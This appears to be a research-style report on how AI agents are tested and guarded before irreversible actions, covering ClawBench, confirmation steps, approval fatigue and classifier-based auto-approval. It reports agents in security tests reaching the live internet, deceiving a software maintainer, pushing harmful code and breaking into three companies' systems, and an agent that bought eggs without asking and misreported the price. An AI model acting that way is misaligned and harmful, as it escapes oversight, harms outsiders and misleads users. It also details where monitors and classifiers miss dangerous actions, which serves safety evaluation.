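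Small differences in the table may be chance, because Qwen's safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across Zhao and colleagues' three separate baselines without predictions. Letting agents request predictions made little clear difference. Agents requested one in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most a fifth of the recorded cases went from unsafe to safe.

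Required predictions raised the safety scores of all four models in office work by 3 to 10 points, so the paper's title understates their benefit for this kind of task. The disappointing results came mainly from simulated household chores, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. In office work, required predictions also multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 6.3, and GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed clearly less of their work. A developer could reduce the extra processing by requiring predictions only for actions that are hard to reverse.

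Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recordings of finished tasks. The models were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are safe. If five transfers in a hundred are risky, a predictor that approves all of them is 95% accurate but catches no risks. Several models caught far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the researchers scored each forecast against what one agent had done next, and another agent might have acted differently.

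The researchers tampered with the predictions to test whether agents used their content. When they replaced Qwen's explanations with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. The blocking program still received the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so it could stop dangerous actions whatever the explanation said. The researchers take such results as evidence that agents do not faithfully use what a prediction tells them, but this one is better evidence that the block provides much of the protection and that a good explanation helps the agent finish its work. When the researchers reversed the verdicts as well, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion, and an agent that can do so little has few chances to break rules.

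A trial run should be more reliable than a prediction because it shows what the action did in the copy. Gemini's safety score was ten points higher with trial runs than with predictions, with no loss of completed work. The safety scores for Qwen and GLM were almost the same with either method. All three models still committed some violations. A trial run covers only one action, and a later action can still break a rule.

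An agent can also treat a reassuring prediction as permission. In one case, an agent noted that filing a formal report was irreversible and asked for a prediction. It received a risk score of zero and filed the report, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. In a household task, the guardrail first blocked an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off, but the strip had no working switch in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live.

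The trial runs were possible because the researchers could copy the whole simulated office. A system can similarly work on a shadow copy of files on the user's own computer. But nobody outside a bank can copy its records, its fraud checks or the person who will receive the money. A trial run of a real transfer would need one of the substitutes that developers use for testing, and it would miss the same things those substitutes miss.

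## Testing on live services: ClawBench and tests that reached outsiders

A test on a live website includes much of what a copy of the site leaves out, such as changing prices, bot checks and the shop's own error messages, but the agent could place a real order. With request interception, the agent uses the real site while a program blocks the one request that would complete the action. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering groceries, booking a dog walker and applying for a job, on 144 live platforms.

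### How ClawBench blocks an order

In one task, the agent has to buy a cleanser and a serum from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam. Before any agent tries it, a person does the task in a browser that records all network traffic. An annotator then picks out the request that would place the order and notes its web address, type and required data. This takes some care because the median human run involved 777 requests.

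The agent then starts in a fresh browser with an invented identity, a new email address and a fake credit card. A tool attached to the browser compares each outgoing request with the stored description. Requests that don't match go through, so the agent can search the shop, fill the cart and log in as usual. When a request matches, the tool saves its contents, blocks it and ends the run, so the shop does not receive the order the agent tried to place.

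The payload, or contents of the blocked request, shows what the agent tried to order and where the goods were to be sent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the payload and a recording of the agent's run with the person's run, then returns a pass or a fail. The agent may take a different route from the person if it reaches an equivalent result.

ClawBench told agents to finish each task without asking for confirmation, so an agent that stopped before the last step to check the total with the user would fail. The benchmark measures whether agents can complete a purchase, not whether they stop to check when they should.

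### What the agents completed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, passing 33.3% of the 153 tasks. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failures, some of which had more than one cause. Bot checks stopped the agent in eight, and it got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five. Seven ended before the final submission, and three turned into endless loops. In four the agent chose the wrong version of a product, and in two it invented information for a form. Only these last two kinds of error would normally leave a user with a wrong order or a false application, so the pass rate is a poor guide to risk here, as it was for account settings.

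The researchers attribute many failures to hesitation at the final step, citing the Soko Glam task as an example. Sonnet put the right products in the cart and was typing the street address when the run ended, after less than three minutes. But the tool had intercepted a preliminary request that the checkout page sent with the address still empty. The tool ends a run whenever it blocks a request, so it probably cut Sonnet off, and this failure may be due to a fault in the interception rather than hesitation.

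Scores also depend heavily on the software connecting the model to the browser. All the scores above come from agents running on OpenClaw. The project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, gives results for the same tasks with another program, Hermes. Sonnet 4.6 rose to 56.9% and GPT-5.4 to 25.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the original comparison, reached 61.4%. GPT-5.4's original score therefore reflects its pairing with OpenClaw, where it gave up early in many runs, as much as the model itself.

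In a newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, a program first checks whether the agent sent the committing request, and a language model then judges whether the payload matched the instruction. The pass rate combines these two results. A lenient judge accepts a payload unless something contradicts the instruction, while a strict judge counts anything ambiguous as wrong. The table shows numbers of runs, converted from the published percentages, for the four strongest models, all using Hermes.

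| Model | Sent the committing request | Correct (lenient judge) | Correct (strict judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 of 130 | 58 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 of 130 | 46 | 24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 of 130 | 45 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 of 130 | 44 | 16 |

For irreversible actions, the most useful figure is the share of committing requests that were wrong. Of Opus 4.7's 71 committing requests, the lenient judge marked 13 (18%) as wrong and the strict judge marked 39 (55%). The gap is too wide to give a precise error rate, but even the lower figure would be alarming for real purchases. These scores date from May 2026, so they may not apply to newer models.

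The project's records are also inconsistent in places. The leaderboard page, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, lists Owl Alpha, running on OpenClaw, as sending the committing request in 48.46% of tasks. The documentation gives almost the same figure for GLM-5.1 on Hermes and only 14.6% for Owl Alpha, so the leaderboard may have mislabeled the result.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

People checked the automatic judge on two models' runs and agreed with it on 93.46% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. The GPT-5.4 figure is misleadingly high, because two judges who mark nearly every run as a failure will agree most of the time.

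The published percentages are precise enough to work out how often both passed the same run. For GPT-5.4, the automatic judge passed 10 runs and the human reviewers passed 13. They disagreed on 23 of the 153 runs. If *b* is the number of runs that both passed, the number of disagreements is

(10 − *b*) + (13 − *b*) = 23,

so *b* is zero. The judge and the reviewers did not agree on a single success, and all their agreement came from runs that both failed. Two judges who passed 10 and 13 runs at random would agree about 86% of the time, slightly more often than these did. Unless the published figures contain an error, the results show that GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded but not which tasks it completed.

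The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 gives 47 runs that both the judge and the reviewers passed, four that only the judge passed and six that only the reviewers passed. This is good agreement, and there is no sign that the judge favoured its own model, since the reviewers passed slightly more of Sonnet's runs than the judge did.

A judge can assess the task correctly and still miss a harmful detail. Sonnet invented a phone number on a form for the charity Make-A-Wish, and the judge passed the run. The same error on a loan or visa application would be serious for the applicant.

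### What the safety claim covers

Zhang and colleagues report that the tool blocked the committing request in all 153 human runs without blocking ordinary navigation. The tool is meant to stop the request they identified for each task, but they do not guarantee that other browsing has no side effects.

ClawBench left out tasks whose effects it could not contain by blocking one request. These include real payments with no safe point at which to intercept them, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and chains of steps in which an early step is irreversible. It also excluded sites that require a code sent to a phone or an identity document check.

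These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove many of the cases in which an agent's mistake would do the most harm. A bank transfer often requires a code, and changing an account's recovery address is an account setting. A trip may require buying a non-refundable flight before booking the hotel, so blocking the flight purchase prevents the agent from reaching the next decision. ClawBench also doesn't test what an agent does after paying, because the run ends when the tool blocks a request. A tester cannot find out whether the agent would have paid again after a timeout, noticed a mistake in the receipt or cancelled in time.

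Some tasks probably end even sooner than their instructions suggest. In one task from the list published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the agent has to create a shelf on the book site Goodreads and add ten books to it. The blocking rule matches the request that adds a book to a shelf. If each book needs its own request, the run ends at the first book, and the agent's other nine choices are never tested.

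Agents can also leave the route the person took. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that switched platforms when they met a bot check. One went from a rental application on the property site Zillow to a contact message on another site, viewit.ca. It is unclear whether the agent sent the message, but the rule for this task covers only an address on Zillow, so it would not have stopped the message.

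The researchers looked for such leaks among 177,687 requests that could have changed something on a server but did not match a blocking rule. They classified almost all as tracking, technical checks or requests that only read data. Another 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and the researchers inspected these manually and found no irreversible effects. This is useful evidence, but the search could have missed a request such as a message to a landlord, which need not contain any of those words.

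The gap is more serious for payments. Of the first 68 tasks in the published list, 16 have a blocking rule that deliberately matches nothing. Nearly all are purchases or bookings, including food deliveries, hotel rooms and concert or sports tickets. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, these tasks rely on the agent having no valid card. But the same documentation describes the tool catching the final request in one of them, an Uber Eats order, before it reaches the company. The two descriptions conflict, because a rule that matches nothing cannot catch a request.

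Such tasks rely on a fake card being declined, rather than on intercepting the request. This should prevent a charge, although the shop receives what looks like a fraudulent payment attempt. The fake card offers no protection when no payment is due. For example, one of the 16 tasks asks the agent to register on the investment site FrontFundr and submit an expression of interest in a start-up. Neither the blocking rule nor the fake card would stop that submission, though the site's own checks might.

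The results fit this reading. Based on their pass rates, the eight models passed about 215 runs in total, but the tool blocked a request in only 111 runs, so at least 104 successful runs ended without a blocked request. The judging rules allow this, for example when an agent fills in everything correctly and then reaches a phone check, or when it attempts a payment that fails.

Agents also leave traces before the final step. According to the documentation, they normally register new accounts during a run, although another answer in it lists account creation among the actions the tool blocks by default. If the first statement is right, each round of testing leaves accounts for nonexistent people on real services. These accounts are a minor nuisance compared with a false order, but they still affect someone else's system.

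### How many clean trials are enough

A perfect record over 153 runs sounds convincing, but it is compatible with a failure rate of almost 2%. Suppose the tool fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

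*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 153 runs it is 3/153, or about 2%. A tool that let one order in a hundred through would still have a 21% chance of letting none through in 153 runs.

Even this limit favors ClawBench. If the researchers used the published rules in their check, at least 16 of the 153 runs did not test the tool, because the rules for those runs match nothing and so could not block anything. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. The researchers tested the blocking rules on the same human runs they took them from, but agents may take routes that no person tried.

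The same arithmetic applies to an agent's own mistakes. To show with the same confidence that an agent gets fewer than one purchase in 1,000 wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 purchases without an error. If one goes wrong, the tester needs about 4,700 in total, with no second error.

The Soko Glam basket cost $46, and Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per task to run. At those prices, 3,000 real purchases would cost roughly $160,000 before tax and delivery: $138,000 for the goods and about $22,500 for the model. Buying 3,000 pairs of running shoes at 120 euros each would cost 360,000 euros. The tester could return many of the goods, but someone would have to pack the parcels, and the shops would bear part of the cost. At ten minutes per run, close to Sonnet's median time, the agents would also need 500 hours of browser time.

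Intercepting the orders removes most of this expense. The wrong product or delivery address is usually visible in the payload, so the tester can count such errors without buying anything and pays only the $22,500 for the model. If the tool let 2% of the orders through, the tester would receive 60 unwanted baskets worth $2,760. With wire transfers of $3,200 each, the same leak would send out $192,000, possibly without any way to recover it. A blocking tool that is good enough for testing small purchases such as cosmetics may therefore be far too weak for testing bank payments.

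Running each of the 153 tasks twenty times would produce 3,060 runs, but these would provide less evidence than 3,060 different purchases. An agent that misreads the delivery form on one website may repeat the mistake in all twenty attempts, and twenty successes with that form would be little evidence that it can handle the next website. To support a claim about online shopping in general, a tester needs many shops as well as many runs.

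Finding a bad agent takes far fewer trials. If 18% of an agent's committing requests are wrong, ten such requests have an 87% chance of including at least one error. Thousands of trials are needed only when an agent makes so few mistakes that a small test finds none.

### When the tests reached real people

ClawBench lets agents use the open internet but blocks selected requests. A July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had no comparable barrier. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off model developers' filters for harmful cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

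AISI counted 19 actions that agents took on the live internet outside the task, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used deception to pressure one of its maintainers, who had not agreed to take part in any test.

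A human reviewer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, so the agents had been able to act for up to three days by then.

The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) is a poor estimate of how often agents take such actions. The runs were not independent, since some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. A single agent also took most of the actions in one sustained effort. AISI adds that the conditions differ from those in which the public uses these models, and that it does not yet know when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

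Several faults in the test's design made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid contacting outsiders, because it had not thought this necessary. However, agents also went beyond the task in some runs with correct instructions, so these faults do not fully explain the behaviour. A written prohibition would not have reliably prevented it either, as the deletion of Summer Yue's emails showed.

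On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were not supposed to be able to reach the internet during the tests. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) identifies as Irregular.

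Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six were involved in the three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is only about one run in 23,500, but with so many runs, even this low rate meant that three organisations suffered a break-in.

The count is also accurate only if the review found every incident. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that a test stayed within its limits, so testers have to check the records of what their agents did.

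Both AISI and Anthropic were testing cyber skills under unusual conditions, so these incidents do not show that a shopping agent would deceive a shop or break into a bank. But they do show why, before measuring how an agent handles payments, a developer should check without an agent that the test environment cannot send money or messages to anyone outside it.

### Stopping a test while it runs

Well before these incidents, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) proposed a monitor for such tests in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, meant to prevent irreversible harm. Just before the agent carried out an internet or file action, the language model GPT-3.5 scored the action from 0 to 100 for safety. A score below a set threshold stopped the test, and people could then examine the suspicious actions.

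The researchers tried the monitor on recorded actions by AutoGPT, an early agent program. They checked 100 of these by hand and found none unsafe, so they wrote 57 unsafe or irrelevant actions and mixed them in to make up 30% of the data. The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad actions, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct.

The second figure would be much lower in an ordinary test. The results imply that the monitor also stopped about 9% of the harmless actions. If only one action in 1,000 were bad, the monitor would raise about 90 false alarms for every real one. The high detection rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers reused the 57 handwritten examples many times. Newer models would probably do better, but testers still have to measure false alarms on realistic data, where bad actions are rare.

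AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. Its general security system detected the July activity only afterwards. AISI will also require a specific reason for giving agents internet access, restrict connections more tightly and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is searching past tests for similar behaviour and plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

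Valverde reports that Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations, notified the affected organisations and tightened its controls. The OECD incident database entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted some AI work and made organisational changes, though the entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

ClawBench's tool allows every request except the one that a person has identified as dangerous. Payment tests could instead block any request that could change something on a server unless a tester had approved it. This would have stopped a message to a landlord on an unexpected website, but it would also break many pages, because websites constantly send such requests to load content or check a form. Testers would have to update the list of approved requests whenever a shop changed its checkout, and each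 request blocked by mistake would make the test less like the live site.

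## Confirmation steps: OpenAI's Operator and the habits of users

A confirmation step is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before the commit point. The agent can search, compare and fill in forms alone, but the user decides whether it takes an action that may be irreversible. The step fails if the agent doesn't ask or if the user approves without noticing a mistake. Since January 2025, OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents ask. Evidence on how carefully people answer came later, mainly from Anthropic, and is much less reassuring.

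### One hundred trial tasks

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) appears to be the first detailed public account of how often a browser agent makes serious mistakes and how often it asks before acting. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It ran on a version of GPT-4o that viewed web pages through screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard.

OpenAI first tried the model without safeguards on 100 prompts similar to the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. OpenAI describes the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. In these five cases, the model sent an email to the wrong recipient, ordered the wrong item for a food delivery, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and twice removed email labels in bulk.

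The reminder may have been the most dangerous of the five serious errors, although it is the easiest to correct, because the user has no reason to check its date until after missing a dose. The sample of 100 tasks is too small to give a precise rate of serious errors, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI also had people try to break the model's safeguards. Its internal testers had to step in before the model caused real harm, and OpenAI advised outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm. Some of them built mock websites, databases or emails instead. OpenAI acknowledges that the findings may therefore miss the worst real-world risks.

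OpenAI trained the released version of the model to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or taking similar steps, and to refuse some tasks, such as bank transactions. In a test with artificial examples, the model refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused.

On certain websites, such as email services, Operator also ran in watch mode, which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Watch mode cannot detect whether a person still at the screen is paying attention, and a single click can commit an action before even an attentive user has time to object. OpenAI does not report in its system cards how many mistakes people catch in watch mode.

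### How often the agents ask

OpenAI measured Operator's confirmation recall, which is how often the agent asks for confirmation before actions that need it. Across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the average was 92%. If every task counted equally, Operator failed to ask in about 49 of them.

A recall of 92% is less impressive for someone who uses an agent every day. If *r* is the recall and each action is independent of the others, the chance that the agent takes at least one of *n* consequential actions without asking is

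1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>.

For ten actions, the chance that the agent fails to ask at least once is 1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>, or about 57%. Most of these unasked actions would be harmless, because the agent usually does the right thing. The figure also depends on the assumption that failures to ask are independent. If an agent always asks before purchases but never before changing a calendar, a user who only shops will always be asked, and a user who only manages a calendar never will.

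OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May, after rebuilding Operator on its o3 model, and recall rose to 94%. The new version asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test. If each category had about 30 tasks, though, that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, by the rule of three.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with other tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) puts its recall at 91.0% but describes this as an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. It also gives new, lower figures for the two versions of Operator, 90.8% and 92.1%. A difference of one or two points between agents may therefore come from the test.

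OpenAI's earlier models learned a single confirmation policy in training, but in March 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a written policy in its instructions instead. OpenAI can update this policy quickly, and outside developers can partly replace it with a stricter or looser one. Users therefore can't assume that two products built on the same model ask for confirmation equally often. The model may also fail to follow the written policy, as an agent did with Summer Yue's instruction to ask before deleting her email.

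OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4 and used it again for GPT-5.5 in April. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to the general figure.

| Agent or model | General recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Chance of at least one unasked action in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | – | – | 57% |
| Operator on o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – | 46% |
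| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 46% |

The general figure has barely changed, but because the test changed, the rows from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable. On the new test, GPT-5.2 had already reached 94%. The results for payments are much better, perhaps because a checkout page is easier to recognise than a form that widens access to a document without making that obvious. For messages, GPT-5.5's 98% means an 18% chance that at least one of ten high-stakes messages is sent without the model asking the user first. OpenAI has released newer models since.

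OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions that accidentally damage data, up from 0.86 for GPT-5.4. In long, difficult tasks that required it to undo its own changes without touching the user's, GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only 57% of the time.

OpenAI's confirmation tables don't include the rate of unnecessary questions. That rate matters because an agent could reach 100% recall by asking before every click, and its users would soon stop reading the questions.

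A high recall also covers only the actions that the test's designers thought of. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Operator's confirmation questions did not protect users on pages that transmit text while the agent is still typing. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue at MIT, the agent needs the user's input to check out a shopping cart, but in some other cases it can carry on if the user doesn't respond.

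### The claimed 90% reduction in risk

OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't explain the calculation, and it reports no experiment in which users answered the agent's questions. The figure is close to the recall of 92%, which suggests that OpenAI assumed users would catch nearly every mistake when the agent asked for confirmation.

Let *c* be the share of mistakes that users catch when the agent asks. If the agent is equally likely to ask whether or not it has made a mistake, confirmations prevent a share of mistakes equal to

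*r* × *c*.

With *r* at 0.92, a 90% reduction requires *c* to be about 0.98. If users catch half the mistakes, the reduction is 46%. Of the five serious errors in 100 tasks, 2.7 would then remain, compared with 0.4 if users were perfect.

Even users who checked every confirmation request perfectly would not get the full benefit of confirmations if the agent is less likely to ask when it has misunderstood the task. This is plausible, because an agent that wrongly concludes that the user told it to buy something has less reason to check. OpenAI measured the agent's errors and its confirmation recall on separate sets of tasks, so its figures cannot rule this out.

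Something similar may have happened within weeks of Operator's release. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged in to grocery delivery services for the agent, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop but moved on to Instacart because the shop had a $20 minimum order. Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert from his credit card app that he had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

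The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service charges, a priority fee, a tip and a bag made up the rest. Operator had not asked permission, and afterwards reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Watch mode evidently did not apply on Instacart, because the agent kept working after he left.

One purchase doesn't show how often this happened. If Operator had asked "Shall I buy these?", Fowler would have learned that it had taken his request to find eggs as a request to buy them, but he might not have learned the actual price. If the agent had written $19.68 in the question, he could have approved a purchase that cost him nearly $12 more.

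### How people answer

Users who see many harmless requests tend to approve the next one without reading it, a habit known as approval fatigue. Researchers have found it hard to measure in ordinary use, partly because a careful user would also approve nearly all of a well-behaved agent's requests.

The largest study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, and data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

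In the first set, about 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That percentage is a share of individual tool calls, not of whole tasks. An agent may make a hundred calls to search, compare and fill in a form before it places one order, so many tasks can include an irreversible action even when few calls are irreversible.

A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures do not measure how often a person approved an irreversible action, because they cover all calls and count any kind of involvement.

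Claude itself classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Their checks on other data showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the 73% as an upper limit. But a customer's own software may include a human review that Anthropic can't observe. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests or simulations. The sample covers only Anthropic's models, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where payments to strangers are unlikely.

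Claude Code users could turn on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 in over 40%. This looks like growing trust, but the heavy users may also be a different kind of person. The data covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

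Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. It argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

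The argument works well for programming, where users can usually test the result and return to an earlier version. It is much weaker for irreversible actions, because interrupting after the commit point is too late. Fowler would have had to watch the screen continuously to stop the egg order. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise. It also has a commercial interest in the argument, since its agents are worth more to customers when they need less attention, though this does not make its data wrong.

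Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, so the researchers could safely record whether testers approved it.

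Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

If Operator's users had caught mistakes at the same rate, confirmations would have reduced the risk by about 13%, not 90%. The comparison is rough, because shoppers may judge a basket of groceries more easily than programmers judge a line of code, but it shows how heavily OpenAI's claim depends on the user.

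According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, attributes 80 of the reports partly to automatic approval and 31 partly to requests that did not tell the user enough. The reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

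An attacker could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking users to approve each action. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire the reviewer or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

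### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic responded by letting a second model handle most approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts actions before they run. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder. A classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block actions, examines everything else.

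The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision on each action and is biased towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user.

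The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the tools' output, which keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page. A separate program scans that output for such instructions.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
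|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most relevant figure for mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to spot.

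In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

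In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier did far better than the people, blocking 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In the published counts, 137 commands were blocked by both the classifier and the testers, 800 by the classifier alone, six by the testers alone, and 110 by neither. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

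This result probably overstates how well the classifier works, because the dangerous commands had replaced routine ones and were unrelated to what the tester had asked for. The experiment did not test the classifier's main weakness, which is deciding how far a real request extends.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task. The safety systems may also have flagged more trivial sessions in auto mode, which would lower its percentage without making it safer.

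BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, describes an outside test with a much worse result. The test's 128 scenarios varied in how risky the setting was and how much an action could affect. Of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, auto mode stopped only 27, a miss rate of 81%. For the types of action that the classifier examines, the miss rate was still 70%. The scenarios were designed to probe the limits of authority, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use, but they suggest that 17% is not a safe estimate for unclear requests. The test used an older model, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

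The design also makes it hard to catch a wrong payment amount. Suppose the user writes "pay the Miller bill", and the agent reads an invoice for $320 but enters $3,200. The invoice is the result of a tool call, so a classifier that works as the engineering post describes would never receive it. The classifier could block the payment because the user had not named an amount, but then it would also block the correct payment of $320.

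This matters more as auto mode spreads beyond programming. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week. Anthropic says it used the earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published measurements cover only Claude Code.

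### When to ask

If an agent must ask the user before every action, its software can enforce that rule without judging which actions are risky. But each question takes some of the user's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking more often can be less safe than asking less often, because each question makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one.

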